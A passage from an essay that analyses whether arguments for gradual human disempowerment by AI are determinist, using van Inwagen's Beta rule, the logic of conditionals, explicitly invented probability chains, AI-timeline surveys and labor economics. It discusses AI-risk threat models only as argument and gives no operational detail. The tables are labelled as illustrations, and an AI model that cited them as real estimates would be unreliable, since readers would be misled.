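The philosophers McKay and Johnson pointed out in 1996 that Beta, in its original form, has a flaw. Van Inwagen also assumed that no one has a choice about a logical truth, and together the two rules imply that if no one has a choice about either of two things, no one has a choice about whether both are true. The textbook chapter *The Consequence Argument* gives the steps. Suppose no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q. It is a logical truth that if q, then if p, then both p and q. No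 one has a choice about that, or about q, so by Beta no one has a choice about whether, if p, then both. No one has a choice about p either, so by Beta again no one has a choice about whether both are true.

McKay and Johnson's counterexample is a fair coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. The coin landed neither heads nor tails, and nobody could have made sure that it landed heads or made sure that it landed tails. It doesn't follow that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way, because if someone had tossed it, it would have landed one way or the other.

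Something similar could happen in politics. Suppose that a government could have convened talks on AI but never did, and that the talks would have ended in either a ban or a licensing system, with luck deciding which. Nobody could have guaranteed which of the two would result, but the government could have ensured that one of them did by convening the talks.

Van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000 and proposed a stricter notion. On the new definition, p has to be true, and there must be nothing anyone can do, or ever could have done, such that p might then have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because someone could have tossed it and it might have landed heads. Under this definition, a technological determinist has to show that nobody could do anything that would give a world without full automation even a chance, which is harder than showing that no government can guarantee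 such a world.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the coin example refutes Beta. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample works only on one reading of "no choice about", and only for people who reject a principle called conditional excluded middle. According to that principle, either the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have landed heads, then someone could have done something that would have made "the coin does not land heads" false, so they did have a choice about that statement. *Incompatibilism proved* (2020) argues that a version of Beta is provable on a suitable definition, and that philosophers should argue about the premises instead. That is good advice for the AI debate too, because even if the rule is sound, it only extends a lack of choice that someone has already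 established.

The words "no one" can also mean either no single actor or no group of actors. Voters together choose who wins a national election, even though no single voter does. Showing that no engineer, firm or country can stop automation alone therefore doesn't show that they couldn't stop it together.

### Why determinism would not make effort pointless

Critics of determinism worry that it makes people passive. Cicero discussed an ancient argument for passivity, which philosophers called the idle argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

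A modern version might be that AI will end people's influence whatever laws they pass, or will leave it intact whatever laws they pass, so the laws are a waste of time. The argument supports despair and complacency equally well, which suggests that something is wrong with it.

Cicero reports the answer of Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus distinguished simple facts from facts that depend on other facts. If Socrates is to die on a certain day, that may be a simple fact, and he will die then whatever he does. But if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if Laius is going to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. A patient's recovery may depend on calling the doctor, in which case the call is as fated as the recovery.

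People's future influence is tied to their actions in this sense if laws, strikes and treaties help cause it. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to arrive whatever barriers people build, as water reaches the valley floor, and they treat it more like the day of Socrates's death. They therefore need evidence that human decisions make no lasting difference to it. The doctrine that every event has a cause wouldn't supply that evidence, since those decisions could be among the causes.

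Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if everything results from a connected web of earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. His objection concerns whether the patient was free to do otherwise, so it doesn't make the doctor any less useful. Similarly, a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI mostly needs to know whether the regulation would work.

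### Multiplying the four steps

The figures below show how little a near-certain premise settles by itself. They are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do nearly all human work | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AI actually takes over that work | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Institutions stop depending on people | 0.7 | 0.40 |
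| People lose influence over institutions | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Someone with these beliefs is almost sure of the capability premise but gives the whole chain only about a one in five chance. Complete certainty about the premise would raise the result only to 0.21. The three later steps matter far more, since the result would be about 0.69 if each had a chance of 0.9. Two people can therefore agree completely about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether the outcome is likely.

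The probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying separately estimated probabilities would usually make the chain look too unlikely, because one step can make others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. If firms and workers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to spend money on training for it, which makes replacement more likely when the AI arrives.

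The final figure of 0.20 also covers only this chain of events. The total chance that people lose influence could be higher, because an ordinary dictatorship or a collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes could cause that loss even if AI never became able to do most of their work.

### How much a policy would change the forecast

Now imagine two authors, Maria and Tom, who both give the capability premise a chance of 0.95. Someone asks each of them what the chance would be if the major powers adopted a binding treaty restricting the most advanced AI. These answers are invented too:

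| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the capability premise, all things considered | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance if the treaty were adopted | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Tom and Maria differ on policy sensitivity, which is how much a given policy would change the probability of an event. Tom holds something like the inevitability thesis, because he thinks even a binding treaty would change almost nothing. Maria does not hold it, because she thinks people could probably stop the technology but almost certainly won't.

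Maria's figures also imply that she considers the treaty very unlikely. If it had more than about an 8% chance, her overall figure couldn't reach 0.95, even if the technology were certain to arrive without a treaty. Her confidence that the technology will arrive therefore depends partly on her doubt that there will be a treaty, so a critic who wants to change her mind should give her reasons to expect one. Those reasons would have little effect on Tom's forecast, which could stay nearly the same even if he thought a treaty quite likely.

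Someone's view of one policy isn't enough to establish that they are a determinist. Tom may think that this treaty would be useless because companies could evade it, but that a treaty with inspections would work. It is fairest to ask about the strongest policy that people could realistically adopt. Almost any author would admit that destroying every computer would prevent full automation, but we learn little from that about the choices people have. If Maria thought nothing anyone did could make a treaty even slightly more likely, she would be close to the inevitability thesis herself, since people couldn't bring about the only remedy she believes in.

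Policy sensitivity can also distinguish the two determinist theses. Tom might think that constitutional protections would cut the chance of the last step from 0.5 to 0.1, which would lower the chance of the whole chain from 0.20 to 0.04. He would believe both that nobody can stop the technology and that people have a great deal of control over what follows. An author who thinks the capability premise is nearly certain under every feasible policy has to look to the later steps for what policy can still change, as Tom does.

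### Where determinism can enter unnoticed

An argument that begins as a careful conditional can become determinist through small changes of wording, most easily by replacing what AI can do with what it does. In the chain above, leaving out the step from capability to displacement would raise the result from 0.20 to 0.33. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door. Inventing something opens the door, but someone still has to decide to walk through it.

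Cicero drew a related distinction in *On Fate* between what an event requires and what makes it happen. A well-dressed traveler on a lonely road gives a robber an opportunity, but his clothes don't cause the robbery. Similarly, AI that can do accounting gives employers the opportunity to use it but doesn't make them do so.

A writer can also define the "if" part so that it already contains the "then" part. If "transformative AI" means AI that has ended people's economic influence, then the claim that people will have no economic influence after transformative AI is true by definition and gives no information about how institutions behave. Kulveit and colleagues write that people may be unable to feed themselves "with sufficient disempowerment". That claim can't be false if "sufficient" means "enough to make people unable to feed themselves", so readers need to know how much disempowerment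 is meant.

Such definitions become dangerous when a probability is attached to them. Suppose a reader is persuaded that AI has a 95% chance of becoming able to do nearly all human work. If the writer then uses the same term for a world in which AI has taken over the work and institutions no longer depend on people, the reader may apply the 95% to that world too, although on the invented figures the right number would be 40%. The slip is worse under a version of van Inwagen's rule, proposed by the philosophers Finch and Warfield, that applies when q follows from p by logic alone. If the definition guarantees the outcome, anyone who has no choice about the "if" part has no choice about the outcome either, without anyone having had to argue for the outcome thesis.

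Dropping the default clause also turns a conditional warning into a stronger claim. Suppose that after AI replaces human labor, people have a 90% chance of losing influence if nobody takes serious countermeasures and a 20% chance if somebody does. If countermeasures are as likely as not, the overall chance is 55%. Readers of a summary that leaves out "by default" will probably think it is 90%.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that whole theories of history rested on this kind of omission. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he complains that John Stuart Mill and others treated trends as unconditional laws and overlooked the conditions they depend on. He did not object to conditional predictions. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his view that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. But he thought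 it was impossible to predict history to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. His criticism therefore threatens the capability premise, which is a forecast about future research, more than it threatens a claim about what employers would do with cheap AI labor.

### Predicted choices are still choices

The hardest mistake to notice is concluding that people have no choice because their choices can be predicted. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, denied that Marx made this mistake. He wrote that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is because of what rational people are "bound, predictably, to do", not because it would come whatever they did. Left Voice, a socialist publication, nonetheless calls his position fatalist. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) defends him by comparing his claim with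 supply and demand curves, which economists use to make predictions even though not everyone is equally rational.

The comparison with economics is helpful, but it is a reason to avoid the word "inevitable". A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, so it implies that they would buy a different amount if the price changed. Commuters may reliably choose a free bridge over one with a toll, but a city could redirect them just as reliably by moving the toll to the other bridge. Similarly, a forecast that firms will replace workers because AI is cheaper implies that they would replace fewer workers if a tax made AI more expensive. A forecaster who accepts this reasoning about costs needs a separate argument to claim that the tax would make no difference.

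Another useful test is whether people would fail if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses an idea, going back to David Hume, that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried. By this definition, you can take a tea break this afternoon even if you never do, but you can't teleport to Jupiter, because you would fail however hard you tried. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this as a complete definition of ability, but it is a good guide here. "Nobody will stop full automation" might mean that nobody will seriously try or that everyone who tries will fail, and only the second meaning supports the inevitability thesis.

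### Adding resistance to the "if" part

Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out resistance. Whether this refutes the conditional depends on how ordinary "if" sentences work. Adding a detail to the "if" part of a true conditional can make it false. For example, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though the match would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen.

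The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained this by comparing possible situations, or "worlds". On their account, "if A were true, C would be true" means roughly that C is true in the worlds most like ours in which A is true. The worlds most like ours in which someone strikes the match have oxygen in them. Worlds without oxygen are less like ours, and striking the match may have a different result there.

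Adding more details can reverse the result again and again, as in this series about AI:

- If AI replaced human labor, people would lose influence.
- If AI replaced human labor and people resisted strongly, they would keep their influence.
- If AI replaced human labor, people resisted strongly and the government had a loyal AI police force, they would lose it.

All three sentences could be true together. The chance of strong resistance doesn't refute the opening sentence, nor do AI police refute the sentence about resistance. To refute the opening sentence, a critic has to argue that we should expect strong and successful resistance in the worlds most like ours.

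Some philosophers deny that both of the match sentences can be true in a single context, because the order of such sentences matters. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would win the race" can be followed by "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would lose", but the reverse order sounds contradictory. On their view, mentioning the broken leg introduces new possibilities that a speaker can't then ignore. Similarly, once a critic of the AI argument has raised the possibility of strikes and new laws, a defender can't just repeat "if AI replaces human labor, people will lose influence". The defender has to say whether the claim covers those possibilities or sets them aside.

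"By default" may mean "if nobody takes countermeasures", but people also use it to mean "normally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes systems for reasoning about what is normally true. In many of them, you may add a detail to the "if" part only if the detail is itself normal. For example, if ravens normally fly and are normally black, then black ravens normally fly.

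This principle makes Jedlička's objection stronger against the "normally" reading. If people normally lose influence when AI replaces them, and replacement normally provokes strong resistance, then people must normally lose influence even when they resist strongly. The "if nobody takes countermeasures" reading can be true even if resistance would succeed, but it is less alarming.

The standard logics of conditionals don't allow people to chain "if" sentences together freely either. Suppose that if firms replaced nearly all their workers, most households would become poor. Suppose also that if the government guaranteed everyone a good income for life, unions would stop resisting and firms would replace nearly all their workers. It doesn't follow that the guarantee would make most households poor. That would follow only if replacing workers would make households poor even with the guarantee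 in place. Each step of a structural AI risk argument therefore has to hold given all the steps before it, just as each probability in the chain was conditional on all the earlier steps.

Inferring "if not B, then not A" from "if A, then B" can also go wrong. In Lewis's example, Boris stayed away from a party to avoid Olga, who went because she hoped to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, and in fact he would gladly have gone. Similarly, someone can believe that people would lose influence if AI replaced their labor without believing that preventing replacement is the only way to keep that influence. Stronger political rights might also preserve it. A reader who makes this inference may wrongly take the warning as a call to ban AI.

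### Learning that AI has arrived and making it arrive

"If" can introduce new information about the world or an imagined change to it, and the two can lead to different conclusions. We know that someone shot President Kennedy, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't shot him, someone else would have.

The difference matters when forecasters estimate what will happen if AI replaces nearly all human labor. If they learned that this had happened, they would also learn something about the society in which it happened. They might infer that treaties had failed, that unions had lost, or that governments had not tried to slow it down. A society that couldn't coordinate before AI replaced its workers would probably find it hard to protect people afterwards.

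Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we don't know whether our society is good or bad at coordination, and consider both equally likely:

| | Good at coordination | Bad at coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI replaces nearly all labor | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance that people lose influence if it does | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If we learn that AI has replaced nearly all labor, we probably live in a society that is bad at coordination, since replacement is much more common there. The chance that people lose influence is then about 0.67. If someone instead introduced the same AI regardless of how well society coordinates, we would learn nothing about our society from its arrival, and the chance would be 0.45. The extra 0.22 comes from what we learn about our society rather than from anything the AI does.

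A forecast based on the news that replacement has happened is useful for deciding how worried to be if it does. It is a poor guide to whether to allow replacement, because it counts weaknesses the society already had as effects of AI. Under causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, you judge an action by what would happen if you took it. Policy sensitivity should likewise measure what would happen if a policy were adopted. A world in which the major powers signed a binding treaty would probably be unusually cooperative, and full automation might be less likely there even if the treaty had no effect. Maria's figure of 0.40 therefore counts against the inevitability thesis only if she thinks the treaty itself would make full automation less likely.

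### A test for any such argument

A reader who wants to know whether an argument about AI is determinist can ask five questions:

1. Is the "if" part about what AI can do, or about what people do with it?
2. Could the "if" part be true and the "then" part false, or does a definition rule that out?
3. What does "by default" exclude, and how likely is it?
4. How much would the strongest feasible policy change the chance of the "if" part, and of the "then" part once the "if" part is true?
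5. Where the argument predicts what people will choose, would they fail if they tried to do something else?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that "if AI labor replaces human labor, then by default" money will stop flowing mainly to workers. The condition is that AI actually replaces human labor, so someone who is 95% sure that AI will be able to do the work shouldn't automatically be 95% sure that the condition will be met. The conclusion is nearly guaranteed to follow from the condition if it refers only to wages, but not if it also covers income from shares or the state.

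The default clause excludes large-scale redistribution, which would be unprecedented but not impossible. Policy could change both outcomes the sentence describes, by limiting automation and taxing AI companies. The sentence also leaves open whether firms would fail if they all chose to hold back together.

The sentence is therefore not determinist, however confident one is that AI will replace human labor. To make it determinist, a writer would have to change "if" to "once", delete "by default" and add that no law could prevent either the replacement or its effect on people's incomes.

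## How well supported near-certainty about the capability premise is

Someone who is 95% sure that AI will become able to do nearly all human work could mean several things, some much better supported than others. The claim could cover only work that people do at a computer, or it could also cover plumbing and surgery. It could be about individual tasks or whole jobs. It might set a deadline, and it might allow AI to cost more than the person it replaces.

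### What counts as nearly all work

Physical work makes up a large share of employment. Management, professional, sales and office jobs accounted for 62.4% of US employment in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* (2026). If AI could do all of those jobs but none in construction, repair, transportation or personal care, more than a third of American jobs would still need people, and implicit alignment would partly survive.

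The article describes *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy up to 2030. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then. If cognitive jobs are about 62% of the total, that is less than a third of all work. Korinek and his colleagues assign no probability to any scenario, and 2030 is very soon. But Anton Korinek also worked on the model behind the chart in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero, so he is willing to consider full automation.

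AI could also be able to do most tasks without being able to do most jobs. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, and AI can do 95% of all tasks, with the remaining 5% scattered at random across jobs. AI could then do every task in only about 36% of jobs. Employers would need fewer people but would still need someone in most occupations.

Expert surveys on the future of AI have defined the capability in question differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about all human work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, used a lower threshold. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered only mainly non-physical jobs.

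| Survey | What AI must be able to do | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, or every occupation | Better than human workers | Less than human workers |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No limit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Up to five times the cost of human labor |

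The institute's definition of AGI requires high-quality work but allows a high cost. An AI accountant that outperformed nearly all human accountants would meet it even at four times their cost, but few firms would save money by switching. The capability premise requires competitive cost, so AGI in this sense could exist before the premise was true even of office work.

### Two dates for almost the same question

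AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do everything people do. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading venues took part. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

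A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the answers should have been close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance for tasks by 2047, and for occupations only by 2116. (Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year, so they are not the answers of the median researcher.)

The gap already existed in the 2016 survey, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 50% chance of all occupations being automatable within 122 years. It was smaller in the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, reports the results of that round.

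| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several. Before giving a date, people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid and made people think more about physical work. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. If so, the later date partly reflects when people expect adoption, and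 researchers agree more about capability than the two dates suggest.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents expected people to have AI that is better at everything but leave it unused for generations. No respondent has to believe that, because different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups would probably have given similar answers to the same question. Researchers don't seem to have a stable collective view for the surveys to measure. The question about tasks gives an earlier date than the one about occupations, so people can cite whichever suits their argument.

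Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI could do every task within a given number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach a given level. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's reached it in 17.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers, combining tasks with occupations and using the median instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The forecasts for all occupations by 2080 and by 2100 had a large cluster near zero and another near certainty. Many researchers are therefore nearly certain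 about the capability premise by the end of the century, but they disagree about whether it will hold.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods but advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people optimistic about their own field. The 2024 round may be biased in the other direction. Portfolio explains that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

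### What "2050" means in the 2026 panel

More recently, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

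A reader could easily take this to mean that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. But 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave a one in five chance that it won't, or at least that most panelists won't agree that it has. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
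|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These figures imply that the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. They are approximate because they combine separate medians, and the experts most confident of AGI may also expect it soonest. They also depend on the panel recognizing AGI promptly. Even so, they are far below 95%, and they exclude physical work.

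A looser definition can give a very different impression. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said that it already exists. The poll is too small to show what the field believes, but it shows how two people could use the same term and disagree by decades about when AGI arrives.

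People who build AI expect much faster progress than most other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published it. Over half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about theirs. The staff see new systems early and use them constantly, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company. Writing software is also a different job from nursing, so both groups could be right about their own work.

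*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of outside experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed with one another a great deal, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### What AI can do now

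METR, a research organization, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that AI could do tasks of only a few seconds in 2019 but could now finish 30-minute tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute put the record higher, at 1.5 hours, on April 20, and on May 8 METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

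The panel's median expert had predicted a record of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Mythos was close to that with more than seven months left. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, though superforecasters said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, and a single model had just doubled the record.

These measurements are good evidence of progress in programming, but they can't show how close AI is to doing nearly all work. METR's tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary jobs hard, including limited resources, missing information and the need to coordinate with others. They also don't include physical work, such as repairing a roof or lifting a patient. And an 80% success rate would be far too low for much work, such as filling prescriptions.

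AI companies' own work shows how far automation can go in a favorable setting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By August, AI was also completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they are about actual work rather than tests.

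The same paper suggests that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Work in hospitals and on building sites has few of these advantages, so Anthropic's figures are weak evidence about nurses or electricians. Forecasts of automated programming are also weak evidence about other jobs. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses as its milestone an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could reach that point while many other jobs still needed people.

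### Reasons for high confidence

Forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 19 years earlier. If researchers expect further revisions in the same direction, they should already be giving earlier dates. In 2023, researchers expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Less than three years later, an automated system had come up with ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops accept weaker papers than the conferences themselves, so this doesn't settle the forecast, but 19 years now looks much too long.

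Researchers may be especially bad at judging which work is hard for machines. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job likely to be among the last that AI could do, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in those fields. The respondents may have overestimated the difficulty of their own work because they knew it in detail. If people in other professions make the same mistake, their confidence that AI can't replace them is weak evidence that it can't.

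Automated AI research could also make past trends a poor guide. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, companies could do far more research, and some of it could go into robotics or making AI more reliable. The gap between programming and other work might then close quickly. This is probably the best reason to be much more confident than the median expert, but it assumes that more research can solve the remaining problems. Some of that research would need slow experiments with real machines and patients.

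Confidence in the capability premise is easiest to defend if the premise has no date. Only 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI was impossible, and someone can reasonably think that a civilization that keeps working on a possible technology will eventually build it. But a warning about the next few decades needs the stronger claim that AGI will be built in that period.

### Reasons for doubt

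The capability premise depends on whether AI can do the hardest tasks, and rapid progress on easier ones may be weak evidence that it can. Most evidence about AI's improved reasoning comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Experts disagree about whether the gains will carry over to other fields, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a steep rise in the length of software tasks that AI can complete can't resolve that disagreement.

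In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods were enough. A breakthrough could come next year or in fifty years, and nobody can extrapolate its date from a graph. Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted applies here, because anyone who could say exactly what the missing idea was would already have it.

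Predictions about robots need separate evidence from predictions about software. In 2023, researchers expected that a machine would be able to fold laundry within ten years, but that none would be able to install the wiring in a new home for 17 years. Faster progress in software than they expected doesn't show that they also underestimated progress in physical work, although they may have been as wrong about wiring as they seem to have been about research papers.

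Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AGI are largely philosophical and concern how technology develops more than the systems themselves. They contrast "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will inevitably change society profoundly, with skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will meet such expectations. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period a prediction should cover, and what path technology will take. Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument.

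They may underestimate how much measurements can settle. A skeptic who said in 2019 that AI would never finish an hour of programming on its own was wrong. But their argument does apply to the inference from such results to AI doing nearly all human work, because that inference depends on whether one expects progress to continue and spread. The burden of proof also depends on how confident someone is, so a skeptic who gives AI a 1% chance of doing nearly all work by 2100 needs an argument as much as someone who gives it 99%.

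A 95% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work by 2100 is higher than the median expert's forecast, but it is reasonable given how often forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The same confidence about all work, including physical work, by 2050 would require a much stronger argument than the present evidence provides. Kulveit and colleagues do not offer such an argument, and their warning doesn't depend on one. With the invented figures for the four-step chain, lowering the chance of the capability premise from 0.95 to 0.4 would cut the chance of the whole chain from about 20% to about 8%, which is still high for a loss that might be permanent.

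## Whether the ability to replace workers leads to their replacement

Even if AI becomes able to replace workers, employers still have to decide to use it, and economists disagree about how much work and income their decisions would leave to people.

### Comparative advantage

The oldest reason to expect people to keep working is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in 1817 to explain trade. A country can gain by importing something it makes better than anyone else, if making it at home would take resources away from something more valuable.

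The same reasoning applies to people and AI. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 20 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer two calls. The AI system is better at both tasks, but each call it answers means five fewer contracts drafted, compared with half a contract for the person. If computing power is limited, the economy produces more when the AI system drafts contracts and the person answers calls.

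Now suppose an hour of the AI system's time costs $1. It can answer two calls in six minutes, so no employer will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful as long as AI capacity is scarce, but not that the work will pay for their food. Horses could still pull plows after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

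Even the guarantee of work is weaker in practice. Recruiting, insuring and supervising people may cost employers more than the work is worth. A minimum wage would make a 10-cent job illegal. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a wage that once covered necessities might no longer do so.

### What the elasticity of substitution decides

Economists often study this problem with a production function, a formula that gives total output for any combination of inputs. A common one has two inputs, here human labor (H) and AI labor (M), with equal weights:

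Y = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can replace the other. If firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the human share of income is H^ρ / (H^ρ + M^ρ). With one unit of human labor and 100 units of AI labor, that comes to 1 / (1 + 100^ρ). (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula for Y breaks down, and economists use its limit, the square root of H times M.)

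| Elasticity of substitution | Human share of income | Wage, compared with having one unit of AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 3.9 times as high |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as high |
| 2 | about 9% | 5.5 times as high |
| Perfect substitution | about 1% | The same |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, human and AI labor are like drivers and trucks. A company with 100 trucks and one driver will pay a lot for the driver and almost nothing for another truck. With perfect substitution, one person working alongside 100 units of AI labor supplies one of 101 identical units and earns 1/101 of the income. If AI labor grows to 10,000 units, the human share of income rises to 99.99% at an elasticity of 0.5 and falls to about 1% at an elasticity of 2.

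The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed elasticity. Two economists who expect the same amount of AI but assume different elasticities can disagree about whether workers will receive nearly all income or almost none. Neither can observe the elasticity for an economy with that much AI.

The wage column shows that workers' pay doesn't have to fall when their share does. At an elasticity of 2, workers receive a much smaller share than at 0.5 but earn more, because the economy is much larger. Workers don't become poorer in any of the four cases. For wages to fall, AI has to take over tasks that only people could do before, or compete with people for something scarce, such as land.

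### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model that takeover of tasks. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a computing threshold that rises as technology improves. Within a task that machines can do, a machine replaces a person one for one. Tasks complement each other, and the simulations set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5, the same value used above, where workers received 99% of income.

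Applying their formula to the same one unit of human labor and 100 units of AI labor gives these results, where a wage of 1 is what people would earn with no machines at all:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Human share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 86% | 18.6 |
| 90% | 55% | 30.5 |
| 95% | 22% | 18.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0 |

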